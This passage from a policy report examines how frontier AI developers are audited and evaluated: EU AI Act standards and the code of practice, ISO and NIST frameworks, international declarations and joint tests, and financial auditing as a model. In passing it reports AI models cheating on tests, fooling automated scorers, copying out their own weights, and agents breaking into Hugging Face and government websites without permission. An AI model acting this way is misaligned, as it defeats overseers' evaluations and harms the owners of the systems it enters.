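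A law can also change who pays for audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to the one before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for ratings. She wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. If contributions were voluntary, any company could opt out and pay its own auditor instead, so legislation looks close to necessary for this reform.

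In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as company safety staff, and full editorial control. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law goes that far. The law could reasonably set the requirements that companies have most reason to avoid, such as publication, the auditor's independence and a deadline, while voluntary agreements provide access beyond the legal minimum. Legislators could then raise that minimum as they learned which kinds of access had uncovered problems.

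## European rules and the standards written to support them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already binds frontier AI developers, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them for breaking it. The act regulates models separately from their uses. Software that sorts job applications, for example, counts as a high-risk use, and its maker will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. If the general-purpose model underneath poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, its developer has other duties.

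The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would pass this threshold in about three days, compared with 29 days for the Illinois threshold. The act has no revenue test, so it could still cover a start-up that earns too little to need an Illinois audit.

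| | High-risk applications | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | CV-sorting software | The model it runs on |
| Detailed yardstick | Harmonised standards, one so far | A code of practice |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Outside check | A notified body for some products | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
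| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only essential requirements and leave the technical details to European standards. Nobody has to use these standards, but a company gains a legal advantage by following one that has gone through the full procedure. In February 2026 the European Commission described that procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In outline, it works like this:

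1. The Commission requests a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to cover ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, but they do not vote or draft.
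3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for comment, which they call the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. Its checklist asks, for instance, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Until then, following the standard has no special legal effect.
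6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the maker of the CV-sorting software follows a cited standard on record-keeping, an authority that suspects its records are inadequate has to show that they do not meet the legal requirements. If the company had used its own method, it would have to justify that method itself. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so it would not help the company against a complaint about biased training data.

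### When a notified body has to look

A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has approved and reported to the Commission and the other member states. The AI Act requires one for only some AI systems. The maker of CV-sorting software checks its own product, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party check, whether or not it follows harmonised standards. The maker of a remote biometric identification system may check its own product only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

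Where the act's own assessment procedure applies, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documents. It can inspect training data and run its own tests, and it can examine the model's parameters if other methods have proved insufficient. These powers are stronger on paper than an Illinois auditor's, but the company chooses and pays the notified body, and in the breast implant case a manufacturer deceived its notified body for years.

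Assessments also require approved assessors, known as notified bodies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the act, lets an assessor already working under certain product laws apply for approval under those laws and the act at the same time. This should make notified bodies available sooner, though those experienced with lifts or toys may still have to learn about AI.

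### One standard so far

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They then adopted an exceptional fast track. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a standard could gain legal force before its drafters have acted on criticisms they accept.

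The first AI standard to complete the whole procedure is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. It covers how a company governs, documents and controls the development of its AI systems. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the act, which requires a quality management system, but not with the articles on accuracy, human oversight or cybersecurity.

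The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is listed for publication in January 2027, and the record-keeping standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to legal effect. If the record-keeping standard takes as long, companies would have the presumption for record-keeping from about 1 September 2027.

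That would be too late for the original timetable, under which most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and will not move if the standards are late again.

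Makers of CV-sorting software would therefore have three months to adapt to the record-keeping standard if everything went to plan. Otherwise, the Commission could write its own "common specifications" to fill the gap. In February it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance.

### What the code of practice requires of frontier developers

By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a standard for the most advanced models. Developers can instead follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts finished the chapter in July 2025, nine months after the Commission appointed their chairs. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs, and Anka Reuel, who later co-wrote the January 2026 proposal for four levels of audit, was a vice-chair.

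A developer that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might create. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

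The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining the tests and why it judged the risk acceptable. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The public gets a summary at most. Developers also have to report serious incidents, and the first report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own
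- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Illinois gives developers only 72 hours, which is faster in most cases, but its duty to report stolen weights is narrower.

The chapter also covers responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four roles that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. These roles resemble the internal layers of the White House accord, but a European regulator can ask whether the people in them have enough staff, money and computing power.

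### External evaluators and the two exceptions

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules, and the developer must give them adequate access. Examples of adequate access include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with the fewest safeguards, all of which go well beyond black-box access. Because these are only examples, an evaluator who gets less has some grounds to complain but no clear right to any one item.

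One exception applies if a model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been through the process. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exception makes sense for a minor update, but it becomes riskier if the scores depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could then find a scoring method that made the model look no more capable than its predecessor.

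The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call lasting 20 working days would count as a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Specialists are scarce, so some developers may really need this exception. Others could qualify for it by offering terms so poor that no good evaluator would accept them.

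Even without the exceptions, the evaluators' work is an evaluation rather than an audit, because they test the model and no independent evaluator has to check whether the company followed its own framework. The AI Office is responsible for checking that, and it can read the framework and the model reports in full.

### Who signed

Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories to the code, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Amazon and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to meet the act's rules on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

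Refusing to sign the code of practice does not exempt a company from the act. Meta still has to assess and reduce any systemic risks its models pose, and it must explain its own method from the beginning and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. Google, which signed, can point to an agreed text when the AI Office asks questions. Its advantage over Meta is smaller than it may look, because signing doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

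### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million, well over a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

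The office used these powers within weeks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these requests but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

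The questions about external evaluations matter most here because they let a public authority find out how often developers rely on the two exceptions. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. The act lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, which Google had opposed in 2021. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office and that whistleblowers now have a confidential channel. Unlike METR at Anthropic, an expert appointed by the office would not need the developer's invitation.

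After the disclosures about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The threat is credible for products sold in Europe but weaker for models that a company does not release, because the act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. It may well not have covered the research prototype that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack.

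### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies that do not want to wait for European standards can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The company decides which parts of the business to include, assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does these things. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a yearly visit from the certifier.

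The certificate does not show that a model is safe. Two companies with sensible procedures for setting, recording and reviewing their limits on harmful answers could both be certified, even if one accepted such answers to 1% of dangerous requests and the other to 0.01%.

The audit firm Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025. METR later criticized Anthropic's staff survey, but that does not contradict the certificate, because a certifier checks that the company has a working process for assessing risk and does not redo the assessment.

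ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. A certifier's auditors must understand AI as well as auditing, and the firm must plan enough audit time for the client's size and complexity and guard its own impartiality. An accreditation body can use these rules to decide which certifiers are competent, so they partly answer Schellman's question. They do not require a certifier to be able to find a dangerous ability that a model is hiding.

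The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool whose bias nobody noticed might pose little risk to its maker's objectives while harming thousands of applicants. EN 18286 exists because of this gap, and a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot assume that it meets the European requirement.

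### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is looser than either of these. Published in January 2023, it groups its advice under four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (identifying the context and the risks), measure (analysing the risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). In 2024 NIST added a guide to generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with weapons and confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests around 200 actions.

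Under NIST's framework, each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate and which suggestions to adopt. NIST does not issue certificates. If a company says it uses the framework, an auditor has very little to check until the company specifies which parts it uses and what it expects them to achieve. This flexibility suits a firm starting to think about AI risk, but it makes the framework a weak basis for the Illinois audits, which must follow "generally accepted" standards.

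### Whether formal standards suit frontier AI

The main argument for formal standards is legal certainty. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says they also help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. A small company making CV-sorting software probably benefits from a text that specifies what records to keep. Auditors benefit too, because they can compare a client's practice with something other than its own promises.

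The presumption of conformity gives frontier AI developers certainty, but it leaves an authority to prove that a developer has fallen short, even though the developer knows far more about its model. This is reasonable if the standard's tests reliably detect danger, but if the tests are poor, the presumption would protect a developer whose dangerous model passed them. The code's lack of a presumption may therefore be an advantage for now.

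Slowness is a more obvious problem. The Commission requested its AI standards two months after METR's first evaluation of GPT-4, and the first of them took legal effect 41 months later. If it requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long, developers could not rely on it until June 2030. Independent experts wrote the code's safety chapter in about nine months, and they could revise it faster than a committee that needs consensus among national bodies.

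Critics also say industry has too much control. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire circulated in the committee. The Commission had no official statistics, and even its officials could see only which national body had appointed each expert. The "independents" category is hard to interpret without knowing whether any of them advise AI companies.

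Some evidence supports the Commission. An association for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and a trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Industry's technical knowledge is also hard to replace. But the EU gives the trade unions an average of only €366,000 a year for all their standards work, and a large AI company could easily spend more than that on this one committee. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of the standards before approving them. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) nevertheless suggests ways to open up the process. Publishing the experts' employers and clients would be a cheap first step.

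The hardest objection to answer is that formal standards are too general for frontier risks. EN 18286 applies to every sector, and a company could follow it fully without learning whether its model can deceive people. More specific standards would have to meet the Commission's requirement for reproducible tests, which is difficult when models recognise tests and cheat on them. Other parts of an audit change much more slowly than these tests, such as how to preserve incident records, what access evaluators need and how they should disclose conflicts of interest. The Commission could request standards for those parts now and leave the tests for dangerous abilities to the code.

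## Attempts to agree common standards and tests between countries

The European standards apply only to what companies sell in the EU, and a developer that releases one model worldwide could face different tests in every country that writes its own. Governments have been trying to agree on common tests since November 2023. At a summit in Britain that month, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted a plan for government agencies in ten countries and the EU to test their next models before and after release, according to Out-Law News. China signed the summit's general declaration but is not one of the ten countries.

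At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of working out shared risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. A threshold would mark the point at which a model's abilities could pose a severe risk, for instance by giving real help to a terrorist group making a chemical weapon. Neither of the two international texts of autumn 2026 contains such a threshold.

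### The call begun by Norway and Finland

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
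2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand asks companies for "mandatory" testing. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the second demand does not ask governments to do so. The leaders also left "sufficient access" undefined, so a developer could claim that black-box access was enough. Hindustan Times points out that the Call does not bind anyone, set any thresholds or create an agency.

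The first 22 signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, the signatories represented 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

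ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of the countries that did not sign may have wanted to lead their own initiatives. France had called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for that week, and Britain preferred to work through the G20. The absence of the United States and China matters more, since the strongest models come from those two countries. The signatories are mostly customers, who can set conditions for selling a model in their markets but have little influence over how a company in California trains it.

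### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November included three of the missing governments and several developers. Around 50 people took part, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes it as continuing the talks that leaders and AI companies held at the G7 summit in June.

The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The first had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, has nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appeared only on the first list.

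The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Fifteen of the 20 countries that launched the Call, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are also missing from the Dutch list. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both the Dutch list and the White House accord.

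The Declaration is not legally binding, but some of its promises are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Who promises | Key words | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | What it contains, and by when |
| Publication of results in a standard format | All | "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" | Who decides what is sensitive |
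| Obeying safety standards | All | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Covers only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Disclosing abilities and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | How much detail |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Covers only operations within their control |
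| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | By when |
| Incident reporting | All | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | Whether to create any new mechanism |

The clause on outside evaluation is the weakest of the developers' commitments. Besides the words in the table, it contains a second "as appropriate" and a condition that evaluations be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outsiders a week of black-box access could meet the commitment without giving them more. The Call had demanded independent evaluation without these qualifications, but no company had to sign it. The softer wording was probably one of the concessions made to get the companies to sign.

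The promise of strict compliance adds little, because companies already have to obey binding standards where authorities have set them, and elsewhere there are none to comply with.

The shutdown promise is more useful because it covers training and internal use, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. It cannot cover copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For these models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards.

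Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA told reporters that the text lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its contents but told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He seems right about outside evaluation, because a developer can always argue about what was appropriate. The promise to publish is easier to enforce by embarrassment, since anyone will be able to see in a year whether the shared public repository of results exists.

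### Three joint tests

The Declaration gives the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a role in making evaluations comparable. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first three joint exercises were meant more to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test than to rank models.

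In the first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it made up answers to questions about a text it had been given. This was a pilot, and none of these topics is close to what people fear most from frontier AI.

Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The testers tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both an AI model and people scored the answers.

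The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some types of harm. The AI scorer's reliability also varied by language and type of harm, which makes the differences in how well the safeguards worked harder to interpret. The testers concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the instructions given to the AI scorer, and clearer guidelines for human scorers.

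The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and tested both open and closed models. They focused on problems with the method rather than the scores because testing agents was so new.

### Why two honest testers can disagree

Suppose two countries adopt the same set of hacking tasks and run them on the same model, which solves each task in one attempt out of five. The first country's institute gives the model one attempt per task and reports a success rate of 20%. The second gives it ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it reports a success rate of 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Both results are correct, but the first is a better guide to what happens when an attacker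 has one chance, and the second to what a patient attacker could do.

A common standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, how long the agent may work, which tools it gets, how much help the testers give it, and what they do if it cheats. How testers handled cheating largely determined METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI scorers can also be less accurate in some languages than in others, which makes test results hard to compare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts in English and to 50 of the same 1,000 in Telugu. An AI scorer catches all of them, but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in English and 10% in Telugu. The testers would report 69 harmful answers in English and 145 in Telugu. A regulator in India might conclude that the model was twice as dangerous in Telugu, although the difference came entirely from the scorer's errors.

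Translation can also change the question. A prompt about evading a particular American tax has no exact equivalent in Kenya. The translator can keep the American details, which makes the prompt irrelevant to Kenyan users, or substitute a Kenyan tax, but then the two countries are no longer giving the same test.

Secrecy makes it harder for countries to agree common standards and tests. A government would rather not send the most useful questions about weapons to nine partners or let a developer see them. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported in 2024 that institutes would share evaluation data and work towards interoperable guidelines for testing. For weapons tests, shared guidelines are probably more realistic than shared data, because institutes could agree on how to run and report a test while each kept its own questions secret.

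### What government institutes test before release

The British and American institutes have gone further in their own work with developers, which relies on voluntary agreements, than in the joint exercises. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it worked with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development and, for Claude, how well the safeguards worked.

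Two institutes testing the same model can at least compare results and see where their methods give different answers. They do not need to agree on a pass mark, because neither has the power to stop a release.

The institutes have been most clearly useful in finding faults that a developer can fix. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers used unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and versions of the models that rarely refuse requests. This was much better access than most private evaluators had at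 the time.

This arrangement depends on the goodwill of developers, who could end it or send a model the day before launch. It also leaves out most of the world, since few governments have an institute that a frontier developer would trust with an unreleased model. The Call's second demand, for trusted evaluation in every region, is meant to address this gap, but its signatories did not say who would pay for it.

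### Australia's audit proposal

After Australia signed the Call, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties wrote to the prime minister in October with a more specific recommendation, independent safety audits of leading AI companies. Under its plan, described in UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, experts would have access to company systems and would have to tell the government about any risks and incidents they found. Illinois, by contrast, lets the developer redact the report before officials see it.

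The committee wrote after learning that, during training, experimental OpenAI models had entered government websites without permission, including a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took several months to identify the problem and tell the government, and later apologised. The committee also wants developers whose models or agents operate in Australia to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

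It also recommended giving the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to new models. Providing this access would be a condition of training frontier models in Australia, so a company could avoid it by training elsewhere. The government had said it hoped to introduce a bill on frontier models and data centres by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027.

### The UN and the Manchester Compact

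The Trump administration objects to the idea of international control. The day after the Call appeared, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

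Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. Singapore's foreign minister proposed considering a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and add common tests for loss of control and misuse. A narrow ban might be easier to sign than a general treaty, but states would still need a way to verify it.

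Britain is seeking an agreement through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. So far it is a list of topics. Getting the United States and China to sign anything on independent checks would be more than the Call or the Paris Declaration achieved, but the text would have to be acceptable to an American government that has ruled out global controls. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so waiting for the compact would also delay domestic legislation.

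### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk AI incidents, and the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. Trump showed no interest in closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters.

In November they met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the talks included the general statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. This makes it hard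 to know whether China understands the commitment as Bessent does, or what would count as breaking it.

Even the hotline needs a small common standard, because each side has to know which incidents to report. For example, the two sides would have to agree on whether Washington must call if an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese server during a test but do no damage. The signatories of the Paris Declaration also face the question of which incidents to report, and have agreed only that classifying incidents in the same way would be valuable.

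China is more open than the United States to working through the UN. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that countries should coordinate their technical standards and agree on a global framework soon. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded on 29 July, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. If Western governments and this organisation each wrote tests, a developer could face two sets of standards.

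### Whether countries should want common standards

One argument for common standards is that they stop countries from competing to have the laxest rules. The Australian proposal shows how such competition could happen, since a government that attaches strict conditions to training may lose the data centre. The danger is smaller for rules on sales, because a company that wants customers in a country has to follow that country's sales rules wherever it trains its models. Common rules are probably needed most for training and internal use, which a company can move abroad without losing customers.

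The other main argument is that one test could replace many, as with electrical goods. If each of the Call's first 20 countries required its own AAL-2 audit at $1 million, a large developer could afford the $20 million total, but finding 20 qualified teams would be much harder. A country that is unlikely to test frontier models itself, such as Sierra Leone, could also rely on comparable results published by others.

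However, a text that everyone will sign tends to be weak. A fairly clear example is the change from "mandatory" testing in September to evaluation "where appropriate" in November, when the signatories did not even include the United States or China. Governments can reduce this problem by treating a common standard as a minimum that each country can add to, though every addition brings back some of the duplicated testing.

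A common test could also stay compulsory after it had become out of date. If the network had made its pilot an international standard in 2024, institutes might still be checking for academic knowledge and made-up answers while agents were learning to message one another and fool an automated scorer. Amending an agreement between 20 governments is usually harder than changing a test in one institute.

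Influence over the standard would be unequal too. Countries with large institutes and AI companies would do most of the drafting, and the rest would get tests designed for other countries' languages and concerns. Kenya's membership of the network helps, as did including Kiswahili in the second exercise, but that exercise covered only ten languages and left out most of the world's.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states may choose different ways of monitoring models. This is a sensible approach, since countries could agree on how to describe a test, how to report an incident and what evaluators must disclose, and still disagree about how much risk to accept. The joint exercises suggest that even this limited agreement would take years.

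Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks governments should not wait that long. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that companies will carry on as before while diplomats negotiate, and that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He is right that neither needs a treaty for this, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests and California sued OpenAI without any international agreement.

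## Financial auditing

Many proposals for auditing AI developers borrow from financial auditing. Illinois requires its AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, and Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the one that inspects American audit firms. Accountants have audited large companies for more than a century, and their rules on evidence are far more detailed than anything yet written for AI. They have also missed some enormous frauds, including some at clients that paid them large fees.

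### How an audit of accounts works

The company's managers prepare the accounts and are responsible for them. Each line implies several claims. If the accounts show $40 million of unsold goods, the managers are claiming that the goods exist, that the company owns them and that they are worth $40 million. The managers also sign a letter confirming that they have told the auditor everything relevant.

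Suppose a manufacturer reports sales of $500 million and a pre-tax profit of $100 million. The auditor works roughly like this:

1. Set the materiality, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, here $5 million. A smaller error can still be material, for instance if it hides a bribe.
2. Work out where a material error is most likely. Sales recorded in the last week of the year are riskier than the rent.
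3. Test the internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch errors. If two people must approve every large sale, the auditor might pick 60 sales at random and look for both approvals. If 5% of all large sales lacked one, the chance of finding no faults in the sample would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the control fails less often than that.
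4. Test the figures. The auditor compares some sales with contracts and payments, watches staff count the stock, and asks the banks directly how much money the company has. If $50 million of sales contain $200,000 of overstatement, and the rest are similar, the total error is about $2 million.
5. Add up the errors, allow for what the samples may have missed, and compare the total with the $5 million.

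The auditor then gives one of four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a specific problem, such as a warehouse the auditor could not visit. An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion for lack of evidence.

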